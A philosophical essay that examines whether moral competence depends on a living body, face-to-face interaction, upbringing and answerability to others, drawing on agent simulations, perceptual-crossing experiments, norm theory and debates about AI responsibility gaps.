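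In their simulations, a run ended if either agent's energy failed, which might have given the agent with the food a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed that incentive in a smaller model with hand-written rules and no learning. In a one-step task, the agent started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent ate the food unless the coupling weight was above about 0.91. Sharing left the agent with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Switching off the coupling, or feeding it a false signal of the partner's energy, stopped the helping. In a corridor task, weights as low as 0.25 were enough for a rescue when staying alive used little energy, but when it used more, no weight that Sanyal tried led to one.

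The finding that observation alone does not lead to helping largely follows from how the agents were set up. Yoshida and Man show before running the first simulation that eating is always best for an agent concerned only with its own energy, so it has no use for what it observes. Sanyal likewise notes that without coupling, nothing the agent knew about its partner could affect its choice, and makes no claim about empathy or moral status. The simulations illustrate the difference between knowing about a need and being moved by it, but critics of embodiment can accept that difference.

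Nothing about the coupling is specific to bodies either. Reward is the fall in drive, so Yoshida and Man's agent earns a reward for its own relief and half as much for its partner's. A programmer could have added the reward for the partner's relief as a bonus for helping, without thinking about homeostasis. Sanyal's agent has no such bonus. Instead, the partner's distress changes the agent's prediction of its own internal state before it chooses. That is a real difference in design, but in both models the agent helps because somebody set the coupling weight high enough.

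Making another's distress one's own also has a moral weakness. A coupled agent could reduce its drive by relieving its partner, or by ceasing to register its partner's state. The simulated agents could not do the second, but the nurse could. If the patient's fear had merely been unpleasant for her, she could have avoided it by hurrying past his bed.

### A need or a model of one

An enactivist will say that none of these agents needed anything. Their "energy" was a number that had no connection with the electricity running the computer. When it fell too low in Yoshida and Man's simulations, the program reset the world and the same network went on learning, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food cannot start over. The experimenters also chose what the agents would pursue. If they had reversed the preference for high energy over low, the agents would have learned to avoid food.

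Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a circular relation in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after that condition. Only one of their simulations, set in an open field, explicitly includes this relation. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move and depends on the other agent to bring it food. This relation is closer to precariousness than a thermostat is, but it is still part of the simulated world.

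The contrast between having a need and having a model of one is less sharp in animals than it sounds, because animals use models to regulate themselves. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal's brain has to estimate from taste how much good a mouthful of food will do, before the body has digested it, and that very tasty food can mislead the animal into overeating. But the animal also has a body that suffers if the model is wrong.

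A robot could have that too. Two robots could run the same program, which makes them act to keep a charge reading high. One runs on the battery that the reading measures, while the other is plugged into the wall and its reading is made up. Both process the same information in the same way, and they will treat patients identically as long as the power stays on. On the substitution test, the plugged-in robot has lost no competence that an examiner could detect.

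An enactivist can reply that neither robot has a need, because neither rebuilds itself. Torrance would accept an artificial organism that did. But it is hard to see why rebuilding one's parts, rather than just depending on them, should make anyone better at noticing fear or at answering for giving tablets late. The most likely explanation is that only self-producing beings have feelings and moral competence requires feelings. In that case the argument from life depends on a claim about consciousness, and it needs evidence that the example of the bacteria cannot provide.

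### Whether embodied machines would share human morals

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that artificial agents with bodies would come to have values much like ours. He is arguing against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Cruz accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks it unlikely in practice, because an agent as flexible as a person would have to be embodied, and embodiment would put it in our situation.

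He describes three facts about that situation. Resources are limited, so agents with different goals have to take one another into account. None of them can flourish fully without cooperating. They also live among tools, buildings, writing and customs that other people made, and can use these well only by learning how others behave. Cruz thinks that human morality grows out of these conditions, so artificial agents that shared them would differ in their values no more than people do. His example of the right sort of intelligence is the dog, which understands life among people, although dolphins and parrots do better in many tests of reasoning.

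The argument shows that such agents would face the same problems, but not that they would solve them the same way. Cruz himself lists conflict and deception among the ways to settle a dispute over resources. Cooperation is also most attractive to agents that cannot get what they want alone, and a sufficiently powerful machine might be able to. Cruz replies that an intelligence too far from human concerns would not seem like intelligence to us. That might be so, but such an agent could still do harm. His premise about embodiment also looks weaker than it did in 2019, since systems trained mainly on text and images have become very capable without living in the world as dogs do.

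Cruz mentions the theory that human compassion evolved from parents' care for their helpless young. He does not rely on it, since engineers do not have to build machines that start out helpless. But he then loses an obvious biological route from self-concern to concern for others. His remaining conditions give an agent reasons to bargain and keep agreements, and Lior could have those reasons too.

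Cruz also reduces the importance of the body in a footnote, where he allows that perceiving and thinking about a virtual world as if one had a body would be equivalent, for his purposes, to having one. An agent would then need to share limited resources with others and depend on their cooperation, but it would not need to be alive.

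## Face-to-face interaction

People can bargain and keep agreements without caring about each other, so enactivists still have to explain how concern for oneself could become concern for someone else. Several look for the answer in face-to-face interaction. As the nurse and the patient talked, each kept adjusting to the other, and what he said changed what she had been about to say. She did not first work out how frightened he was and then apply a remedy. On this view, some of her understanding depended on the exchange, and may even have consisted in it.

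### Exchanges with a life of their own

In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) describe two people trying to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step to the other side, and so on. Each matching step leaves them face to face, which makes another matching step likely. The encounter continues, although both are trying to end it, until one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

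Coordination of this kind needs little thought and can be hard to avoid. In one experiment, people in pairs each swung a pendulum by hand and tried not to synchronise. Their swings were independent when they looked away from each other, but tended to synchronise when they could see each other.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an encounter as a social interaction if the people in it adjust how they affect each other, if this gives the encounter a pattern that sustains itself for a while, and if each person can still act independently. People who warm each other at a crowded bus stop are not interacting in this sense, because they do nothing to regulate the exchange of heat. A dancer who goes limp and lets her partner carry her around the floor also stops interacting, because she no longer acts independently.

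People make sense of things partly by moving and talking, so coordinating with each other can change what each of them understands. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making. In one of their examples, two people talk over a video link with a slight delay. One praises a presentation, hears no immediate reply, suspects disagreement, and adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. The other, who may have been about to agree, replies that somebody has to do it. They end up with a lukewarm opinion that perhaps neither held at the start.

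Other exchanges are more deliberately cooperative. In a game of charades, a player draws a square in the air to mean a window. His team guess "picture" and "wardrobe", so he changes the gesture until they get it. The gesture now has a new meaning for this group, and they can use it again.

These examples show that an exchange can have a result neither person intended. It is less clear that the exchange is more than two people responding to each other. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that an interaction does not, in general, reduce to individual behaviour. But someone who knew how wide the corridor was and how each person reacts to being blocked could predict all their movements.

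### Moral character between people

Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, draw on this work to argue that ethical theories concentrate too much on what the individual should achieve, which rules she should follow, or what sort of character she should have. They want to supplement these theories, not replace them. On their account, the moral character of a situation arises partly from meanings that emerge between the people in it, so we should appraise the interaction as well as each person.

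Their main example comes from a handbook for dementia carers. Audrey has fairly advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. A care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move left and right, searching for a face. Later that day, an untrained volunteer with dyed hair and Doc Martens sits close to her and catches her eye. She gives Audrey sips of tea and strokes her face, and they beam at each other.

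Colombetti and Torrance recommend looking at how the people in each pair affected each other, rather than blaming the assistant and praising the volunteer, as we naturally would. Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforced each other, while Audrey's delight contributed to how the volunteer's visit went. They conclude that we should be humbler in our moral judgements, because we sometimes share responsibility when others behave badly around us, and others deserve some of the credit for our good behaviour.

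This seems right about the volunteer's visit, since there would have been no shared joy without Audrey's response. It is much less convincing about the meal, because the assistant could have looked at Audrey and Audrey had no way to make her. If Audrey's searching eyes made the assistant uncomfortable, that may help explain the assistant's behavior, but it doesn't make Audrey partly at fault. Colombetti and Torrance also suggest that the assistant may have been tired after a long shift. If so, some of the responsibility may lie with whoever arranged the shifts, who was not in the room.

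Urban (2014) objects in *Toward an expansion of an enactive ethics* that Colombetti and Torrance consider only face-to-face pairs. Urban recommends borrowing from care ethics, which treats people's dependence on one another as central to morality and has long studied unequal power and institutions. An account of Audrey's meal would then have to consider how many residents one assistant must feed, who decides this, and whether anyone would notice if the meals went badly. Urban thinks enactivism can in turn help care ethics explain how institutions change, since norms last only as long as people keep acting on them, and people sometimes reinterpret them as they do so. If one assistant started to look at residents while feeding them and her colleagues copied her, the home would have a new norm.

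Enactivists have since developed these ideas into an ethics of participation. They describe getting to know someone as an engagement that changes both people, and they think it can fail in two ways. One can force the other person into a fixed idea of him, as the nurse would have done if she had put the patient down as a case of "pre-operative anxiety" and recited a leaflet. Or one can leave him alone out of a respect that amounts to indifference, as she would have done if she had taken his "fine" as final. They are also wary of appeals to empathy and togetherness, which can hide conflicts. They point out that researchers have often treated autistic people as mere objects of study, and argue that people with experience of autism should lead the conversation about it.

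This version addresses power and exclusion, which answers part of Urban's criticism. Its standard for conduct is largely whether the conduct opens or closes possibilities for people to develop. That standard is attractive, but someone could accept every claim about how people interact and still reject it, as they could with Varela's appeal to the relief of suffering.

### Babies and recorded mothers

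Some of the evidence that live interaction matters comes from infants. If a mother who has been playing with her baby suddenly keeps her face still, the baby becomes distressed, perhaps simply because her face no longer expresses anything. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen tested whether babies would also be upset by a mother whose face was expressive but who didn't respond to them. They had mothers interact with babies about two months old over a double video link, then replaced the live picture of each mother with a recording from earlier in the same session. The mothers looked as warm as before but no longer responded to what their babies did, and the babies became upset. De Jaegher and Di Paolo infer that the interaction itself must have mattered to the babies.

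Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Philippe Rochat and colleagues reported in 1998 that two-month-olds did not reliably respond differently to their mothers live and in replay, but in 1999 Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues reported that babies of the same age did. Babies tire quickly, and a replay has to come after the live exchange it repeats, so a baby who fusses during the replay may just be tired. Nadel's team tried to rule this out by switching back to the live mother afterwards.

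Even if the effect is real, a critic can explain it in terms of information. A baby who has learned that her smiles tend to make her mother smile can detect when they stop doing so. This requires her to track how her actions relate to her mother's, which an individual brain could do.

### Finding another person on a line

The infant studies inspired an experiment with adults that removed almost everything from an encounter except responsiveness. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, put two blindfolded people in separate rooms. Each used a mouse to move left and right along an invisible 600-pixel line whose ends joined in a loop. Whenever a player met an object on the line, a device touched a finger of the player's free hand, and every object felt the same.

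Each player could meet three things, each four pixels wide: the other player, a fixed object, and a lure that stayed 50 pixels away from the other player and copied that player's every movement. When the players met each other, both felt a touch. When a player met the lure, that player felt a touch but the player being copied felt nothing. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) compares meeting the other player to looking into the eyes of someone who is looking back, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

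Ten pairs took part. The experimenters asked them to click whenever they thought they had met their partner, and told them that there would be a moving object, but not that it copied the partner. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, report the results, matching each click to the touches in the two seconds before it. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how the clicks would have been distributed if players could tell moving things from the fixed object but not their partner from the lure.

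| What the player met | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Share of clicks if partner and lure seemed alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, although the lure moved exactly as the partner did. But players were no more likely to click after touching their partner than after touching the lure. They clicked on their partner more often because they came across their partner more often. The partner and the lure together received 89 per cent of the clicks, and the partner accounted for 52 of every 67 touches on the two. Dividing the clicks in the same proportion would give the partner about 69 per cent (89 × 52/67), slightly more than the actual figure.

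The players met so often because they turned back to look for the source when they felt a touch. When two players met, both felt it and turned back, so they kept crossing each other. When a player met the lure, only that player turned back. The partner felt nothing and sooner or later moved on, taking the lure along. The fixed object was easy to find again, but players learned to recognise it because it was always in the same place.

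Lenay and Stewart conclude that the individuals failed at the task while the pair succeeded, but the strength of this effect seems to vary. *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism* (2018) counted each unbroken contact as one encounter, and its participants met their partner 96 times on average, the lure 86 times and the fixed object 62 times. The number of encounters in that study depended more on whether a thing moved than on whether it responded.

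### Where the understanding happens

The philosophers Mitchell Herschbach, John Michael and Søren Overgaard have resisted the idea that social understanding can consist in interaction itself. In their view, interaction gives each player information and keeps the two in contact, but any understanding comes from mechanisms inside each player. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami take this criticism seriously in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (2014). They grant that players who clicked at random would have had much the same success, because players spent so much of their time with their partners. The pair may therefore have found each other without either person realising it.

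Froese and colleagues suspected that players had failed to recognise each other because nobody had asked them to cooperate. They told 17 pairs to help each other as teams in a tournament. Each player could click once in each of 15 one-minute trials. Players won a point for a correct click and lost one for a wrong click, but did not learn their score during the game. The median player got 92 per cent of clicks right.

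This time the players could tell their partner from the lure. They clicked on the partner 338 times after 28,996 touches, and on the lure 33 times after 5,046 touches. If they had clicked at the same rate on both, about 55 of the 371 clicks would have gone to the lure.

Players also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence. The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. A player who was the only one to click correctly therefore felt the partner's presence no more clearly than one who clicked wrongly. The difference between shared successes and wrong clicks fell just short of statistical significance. Before shared successes, players had alternated more between touching and being touched. They often clicked within two seconds of each other, though neither could feel the other's click. *The Feeling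 Is Mutual* (2020) likewise found that a clear sense of the other person was associated with mutual recognition, not with one player recognising the other.

Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction was part of the players' recognition of each other, but their results also help the critics. In the original experiment, the pair did something that neither player could do alone, but arguably neither understood anything. In the tournament, players recognised their partners, so an individual ability could explain their success. A good spell of turn-taking would give both players strong evidence at the same time, which would explain why they clicked and felt sure together. An enactivist can reply that this evidence existed only because the players took part. That is true, but the interaction could produce the evidence without being part of the recognition, just as a lamp lets a person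 see without being part of her seeing.

### Replacing the partner

In the substitution test, we remove the other person while keeping the information the same. A recording removes some of the information too. The recorded mother's smiles look the same, but the baby can no longer learn from them how her own smiles affect her mother. If people do worse with a recording, the critic can attribute this to the missing information.

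In one version of their experiment, Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell) and asked 20 people to identify their partner's sound. In the first two sessions the lure copied the partner live, and they were right 65 and then 75 per cent of the time. In the last two sessions the lure replayed a recording of the partner's earlier movements, and they were right 85 per cent of the time in both. The improvement may reflect practice. Someone who had ruled out the fixed object and guessed between the other two would be right half the time, so people can tell a responsive partner from a recorded one. Froese and colleagues point out, however, that they could do this by noticing which of the moving sounds they heard more often.

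A simulated partner is a fairer substitute because it can respond. Computer models of the task, with simulated agents as players, support the same explanation of how players find each other. A program that turned back at every touch should be able to keep a human player in contact in much the same way. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would not call this a social interaction unless the program was autonomous in their sense, which requires it to sustain itself under precarious conditions. Yet the human player could feel the same touches and do just as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a partner's responsiveness matters, but not that the partner has to be alive.

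The same substitution is more troubling in Audrey's case. If a face on a screen followed her eyes and smiled whenever she smiled, she might beam at it as she beamed at the volunteer. Many people would still think she had missed something, because nobody had been glad to see her. That is a good reason to want a person there, but it concerns what the volunteer felt and what Audrey is owed rather than how well their movements fitted together.

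### From finding someone to understanding what he needs

The studies of players on a line, known as perceptual crossing experiments, concern only noticing that someone is there. Interaction also helps with subtler kinds of noticing. De Jaegher and Di Paolo point out that we find out how soft a sponge is by squeezing it. Similarly, the nurse finds out how frightened the patient is partly by pulling up a chair and seeing how he responds. A camera on the ceiling could not provide this information in the same way, because it does nothing for him to respond to. A functionalist can accept all of this and call the interaction an active way of gathering information.

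Interaction can also produce considerate behaviour that nobody planned. Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, give the example of passengers on a crowded bus who each shift a little to make room for a newcomer. They argue that people can cooperate like this without first forming a shared intention. This is a useful account of moral performance, but the passengers might all move without grasping why the newcomer should have any of their space.

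Moral understanding is further from what these experiments measured. Two players can find each other without learning anything about what the other wants or needs. People can also coordinate well with someone they wish ill. De Jaegher and Di Paolo mention that a heated argument can be well coordinated, and a confidence trickster has to be very responsive to his victim.

The nurse also had to keep in mind the patients waiting for their tablets, and the better her talk with the frightened man went, the more easily she could have forgotten them. People can also understand why it is wrong to cheat someone they will never meet. Moral understanding therefore does not always involve live interaction. De Jaegher and Di Paolo believe that people learn to understand others from a distance by first interacting with them, though they acknowledge that they have not argued for this. If they are right,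 that alone shows only that the ability to understand others from a distance causally depends on earlier interaction.

A more decisive experiment would measure moral understanding and separate live contact from the information it provides. One group of trainee nurses could talk live over video to an actor playing a patient with a hidden worry, choosing between two things to say at each of four points, which allows 16 conversations. The experimenters could film the actor in all 16 and use the films with a second group, so that they too would see a fitting reply whatever they chose. Both groups would believe the actor was live. Afterwards they would meet new patients, some of whom differed in ways that mattered morally and some in ways that did not, and explain what they would do for each.

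If both groups did equally well, the live actor would have contributed nothing beyond information, at least for adults who had already spent their lives among other people. If the live-actor group did better, a critic would suspect that the films had left something out, such as a glance in response to a trainee's hesitation. The experimenters could then add films with such details and repeat the test. A gap that shrank each time would support the critic. If the gap stayed the same however closely the films matched a live conversation, the critic would have to explain what information was still missing.

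## Upbringing, shared norms and answering to others

The trainees in such an experiment would have learned from other people for twenty years before meeting the actor. Their parents comforted and corrected them, they picked up words like "cruel" and "fair" from people who already used them, and anyone they let down could complain. Philosophers have based a different claim on each of these facts. The first is that people become good only if others bring them up well. The second is that moral words and rules get their meaning from a shared practice, so nobody could grasp them alone. The third, and most ambitious, is that being a moral agent partly consists in being answerable to others, who can make demands, blame and forgive.

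### Good habits and early care

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. A girl who shares her sweets only because her father tells her to is not yet generous. With practice and praise, she comes to enjoy sharing and to feel ashamed of keeping everything for herself, and then she can properly understand the reasons for sharing. Aristotle doubted that teaching could begin with the reasons, because he thought someone with bad habits would not listen to an argument for living differently, or understand it if he did.

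Care ethics, which grew partly out of Gilligan's dispute with Kohlberg, starts with infancy. Children survive only if someone feeds and comforts them for years and gets little back. Annette Baier described people as "second persons" because they learn how to be persons from those they depend on. Nel Noddings thought that someone who feels no wish to help can still find a motive in remembering times when she cared for others and was cared for.

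In cognitive terms, an upbringing is a large supply of examples with feedback. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, develops this idea from research on infants, who constantly predict what will happen next and learn when they are wrong. The most important things around them are people, whose behaviour depends on what they want and believe, so to predict better, infants have to start representing other minds. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and in their second year they try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. They also learn to represent situations without centring them on themselves, much as a foraging animal needs a map that still works when it moves. Railton argues that moral judgement needs the same ability, because it requires seeing how much something matters to somebody else.

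Trust also has a place in this account. An infant who refused to rely on anyone until she had evidence of their reliability would cut herself off from that evidence. Railton describes her trust as something like a "prior", a starting assumption that experience can later revise. His description explains why a learner that trusted nobody would learn little, though a care ethicist will find it a thin description of a baby's attachment to her father.

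Children do more than absorb what adults approve of. Railton cites findings that three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. This partly answers the worry that a trainee whose senior colleagues hide diagnoses would learn only to deceive patients smoothly. She can also learn by watching how patients react, which her colleagues do not control. But watching patients teaches her only about visible harms, so it would not reveal any harm done to a patient who never discovers the deception.

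Railton thinks that adults judge conduct using models of people built up in this way. His evidence comes from informal polls of undergraduates in his ethics lectures. In each case he presented, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one other person.

| Case | What one could do | Students who say one should | Trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
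| Switch | Send the trolley down a side track, where it kills a worker | About 80% | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which leads another worker to step onto it | 70–90% | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | Push a large man into the trolley's path | About 25% | Mostly lower |
| Beckon | Beckon to a large man some way off, so that he steps in front of the trolley | 30–40% | Mostly lower |

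Most students reject beckoning even though it requires no contact. This counts against the explanation that people answer Footbridge as they do because they recoil from killing with their own muscles. Railton suggests that they are asking what sort of person would do such a thing. However, they may distrust the roommate because they already think the act was wrong, so the polls do not show which judgement comes first.

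If Railton is right, machines could in principle learn ethics without a human upbringing, by watching people and working beside them. He thinks they would not need to feel what people feel, as long as they could model other people's goals and give those goals weight for their own sake. They would get the models by learning to predict people, but it is less clear what would lead them to give the goals weight. Railton describes infants as disposed to cooperate from the start, so he assumes some concern for others before any learning happens, as Yoshida and Man did when they set a coupling weight for their simulated agents.

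### What a moral word means

In McDowell's example from Wittgenstein, nothing in the pupil's past answers settled how he should continue adding 2. Many readers of Wittgenstein conclude that there is a correct way to continue only because other people share the practice and can correct him. Someone entirely alone could not distinguish following a rule from merely thinking she was following it.

Tyler Burge argued for a similar conclusion about meaning in 1979. In his example, a man who has arthritis in several joints tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and inner history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh, so that what he says is true. One belief is false and the other is true, so they must be different beliefs, although nothing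 inside the man is different.

Moral words seem to work the same way. Suppose a new nurse thinks that patients consent to an operation by signing the form. Her colleagues use "consent" only for agreement by someone who understands what he is agreeing to, so she is wrong to think that a man who signed without reading the form consented. In a hospital where "consent" just meant a signature, a nurse with the same inner states would be right.

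This means that people need a community to have certain thoughts, but the community can still be wrong. The man in the other hospital still doesn't know what the surgeon is going to do to him, and a reformer there could point this out using words other than "consent". Shared practice determines what "consent" means, but not whether a signature is enough to justify an operation.

### Norms as expectations

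Cognitive accounts reinterpret a shared practice as a pattern in what individuals expect and want. The sociologist Talcott Parsons offered an early and rather simple version, in which people absorb their society's norms into their character during childhood and so conform whatever others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the evidence counts against this as a general theory. People easily pick up new norms when they marry or go from being students to teachers. One study found that discrimination depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, rather than on what they personally thought right.

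The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, therefore builds other people's conduct into the definition. Her social norms apply to situations where people's interests conflict but they can all gain by cooperating. A rule for such situations is a social norm in a group if enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this kind.
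2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough other people to follow it and believe that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some of them may also need to believe that others might reward or punish them.

A norm can exist while nobody is following it, because people may prefer to follow it if they have certain expectations of others, but lack those expectations. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull found that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and be owed a favour. They would have had no reason to avoid this help if they had no norm of returning favours.

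Bicchieri also gives a formula for how a norm changes what people want. Suppose two nurses, Ann and Bea, share a night shift. Each can answer the other's call bells when she is busy, or ignore them. The numbers in the second column measure how easy each nurse's shift is. The formula subtracts something from both nurses' scores when one breaks the norm and the other keeps it:

value = ease − k × (what the breach costs the other nurse)

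Here k measures how much a nurse minds a breach, whether she commits it or suffers it. If Ann ignores Bea's bells while Bea answers hers, Bea gets 0, which is 2 less than if both had helped. The last column assumes that k is 2 for both nurses.

| What they do | Ease (Ann, Bea) | Value with the norm (Ann, Bea) |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Ann helps | 0, 4 | −4, 0 |
| Only Bea helps | 4, 0 | 0, −4 |
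| Neither helps | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the norm, Ann has an easier shift if she ignores Bea's bells, whatever Bea does. The same is true of Bea, so they each end up with 1 when they could have had 2 by helping. With the norm, Ann prefers to help if Bea helps (2 against 0) and to ignore the bells if Bea ignores hers (1 against −4). Her best choice now depends on the probability, p, that Bea will help. Helping is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) to Ann and ignoring the bells is worth 1 − p, so helping is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

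The more Ann minds breaches, the less assurance she needs. For any k above 1, the probability has to exceed (2k + 1)/(4k − 1), which falls towards one half as k grows but never reaches it. So however much Ann cares about the norm, she will stop answering Bea's bells if she thinks Bea will probably ignore hers.

That is a believable account of favours between colleagues, but it would be a poor account of moral competence, because each bell is a patient calling for help. Bicchieri herself says that expectations about others sustain social norms but do not necessarily sustain moral rules. Her account also requires Ann to believe that others think she ought to help, and Bicchieri deliberately does not explain the basis of that "ought".

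People's expectations of one another can also be wrong across a whole group. In the early 1970s, all the landlords in an Oregon survey said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Everyone may likewise follow a norm that nearly everyone privately dislikes, because each person mistakes the others' obedience for agreement. A newcomer who learned exactly what people expected would follow the norm too, and would know no better than the others whether it was right.

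### Conformity as prediction

Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, treat conformity as a kind of prediction. They use active inference, a theory on which people choose actions they expect to reduce their uncertainty and bring about the outcomes they prefer. They add a third source of value, "deontic value", which an action has because it is what one does in such a situation. A person who stops at a red light at four in the morning, with nobody around, learns nothing by stopping and gets home later, but the light prompts the action directly. *Representation Wars*, which uses the same theory, describes such actions as guided by what a typical other person would do.

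On a ward, a drawn curtain around a bed works like the red light. Nurses ask before opening it and don't stop to consider who expects what. Constant and colleagues explain the strength of such cues by counting past behaviour. If staff have asked on 9 of the last 10 occasions, asking has a probability of 0.9, and one colleague who opens the curtain without asking lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82. If they have asked on 900 of the last 1,000 occasions, the same lapse lowers it only to about 0.899. Years of consistent behaviour have made the curtain a reliable sign, so a newcomer can learn much of what they need to know from the room itself.

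This plausibly explains how people behave acceptably without much thought. But a nurse who hears choking behind the curtain should go straight in. The model allows for this, since deontic value is only one of the things that determine an action, and a strong enough preference for keeping patients alive could outweigh it. In that case her competence lies largely in having that preference and knowing when it matters more than respecting the curtain, and she can't get either from a count of what people usually do.

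### Resentment and demands

Even if expectations explain why Ann answers Bea's bells, they may not explain why Bea is entitled to complain when Ann doesn't. P. F. Strawson approached moral responsibility through such complaints in 1962. He pointed out that we resent people who show us ill will, feel grateful to those who show us goodwill, and sometimes forgive, and he called these responses the reactive attitudes. We can also take an "objective" attitude and regard someone as a problem to manage. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* quotes Strawson's remark about a person regarded this way, that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". If a delirious patient hits a nurse, she will hold his arm and call for help, but she will probably not resent him as she would resent a colleague who hit her.

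Stephen Darwall's work on the "second-person standpoint" concerns what a complaint like Bea's adds to the facts. Suppose somebody is standing on your foot. You might point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. Or you might tell him to get off, which addresses him as someone who has no right to stand there and must answer to you if he stays. Darwall thinks moral obligation always involves demands like this. He also thinks a demand makes sense only if the other person can recognise its authority and act on it, an ability he calls second-personal competence.

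Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, connect this tradition with the idea of moral skill. Drawing on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they compare responsible agency to mountain biking, which takes practice to keep up, rather than to lactose intolerance, which a person simply has. Other people's reactions do much to maintain this skill. On this view, blame is justified largely because it makes people more sensitive to what is at stake next time. It has this effect because people are vulnerable to it. They feel shame and guilt, and they can lose the trust of people they need.

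Vallor and Vierkant argue that AI systems have no such vulnerability, and that the people who build and run them often have too little of it. They call this the vulnerability gap. In their example, a clinician misses a diagnosis, the patient is permanently disabled, and the clinician honestly cannot say why she got it wrong. She still has to answer to the patient, and his pain and anger may make her more careful or readier to consult a colleague. In another version, the patient uploads his results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake. A medical professional checks samples of the system's diagnoses and works alongside engineers and data scientists, but none of them ever meets patients. The patient does not know who should answer to him, and perhaps they don't know either.

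To show that the system's opacity is not the main problem, Vallor and Vierkant change one detail of the case, so that a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system. This doctor may understand the diagnosis no better than the checker did, but clearly has to answer for it. The comparison is close to a substitution test, because the two people know the same things about the diagnosis and differ only in their relation to the patient. However, it only shows who has to answer for a particular mistake and doesn't explain what makes a being capable of answering at all.

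The same gap exists for people with very little power. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces a stranded passenger but can only repeat what is on her screen. She can feel the passenger's anger, but she learns nothing from it because she had no part in the cancellation and can do nothing about it. They think her position also morally injures her.

Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that reliably following moral norms would be enough to make a machine a responsible agent. Vallor and Vierkant disagree, because they say the point of holding someone responsible is to develop an agent who understands moral reasons, and a machine's good conduct derives entirely from the understanding of its designers, users and regulators. They are right that good conduct alone isn't competence. But a child's first good conduct also derives from adults who understand more than she does, so a machine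 can't be disqualified just because its good conduct comes from others. Vallor and Vierkant also need to show that the machine never comes to understand the reasons for itself. The vulnerability gap doesn't show this, because a being might understand why it was wrong to hurt someone and still be unaffected by the victim's reproaches.

A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless takes responsibility for that being true. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot take responsibility, this affects when their outputs can give anyone a reason for belief.

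### A nurse without a past

In his essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys him as he stands nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks off and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by his words, because he has never learned them from anyone or interacted with the things they are about.

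Suppose this happens to the nurse just before her evening round. The copy has every cognitive property that depends only on what is inside the nurse, but has had no parents, training or colleagues. The copy comes onto the ward, notices the patient's grip on the bed rail, pulls up a chair and stays for twenty minutes.

If the copy is as competent as the nurse, then upbringing is a cause of moral competence but not part of what competence is. The copy has the habits, sense of shame and ability to notice fear that the nurse got from her upbringing, but she got them from a bolt of lightning. Aristotle could agree that she has a good character, since for him a virtue is a settled state of a person, though this would be a strange way to acquire one. A care ethicist might object that she only seems to remember anyone caring for her. That is sad, but it is hard to see what it would prevent her from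 doing for the patient. The case does not offer a practical alternative to childhood.

If Davidson is right about meaning, the patient's fear cannot be the copy's reason for staying, because she has no thoughts about fear or about him. Her behaviour would be moral performance without competence, even though her brain is doing everything the nurse's would have done. Critics of embodiment can treat this as a reason to reject Davidson's view, and many people will sympathise. These critics can say that competence depends on the role a state plays in her thinking, and that this role is the same in both women.

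Wittgenstein and Burge make the problem easier to resolve, because they emphasise taking part in a practice more than having a long history with it. The copy uses the same words as her colleagues, and if the ward sister tells her that she has misunderstood "consent", she will accept the correction. By the end of the shift it would be odd to deny that she means what they mean, but it would also be odd to say that she gained moral competence during the evening, because she did not become able to do anything new. If the claim about meaning is true, it limits how we may describe her thoughts, but it does not show that she lacked an ability.

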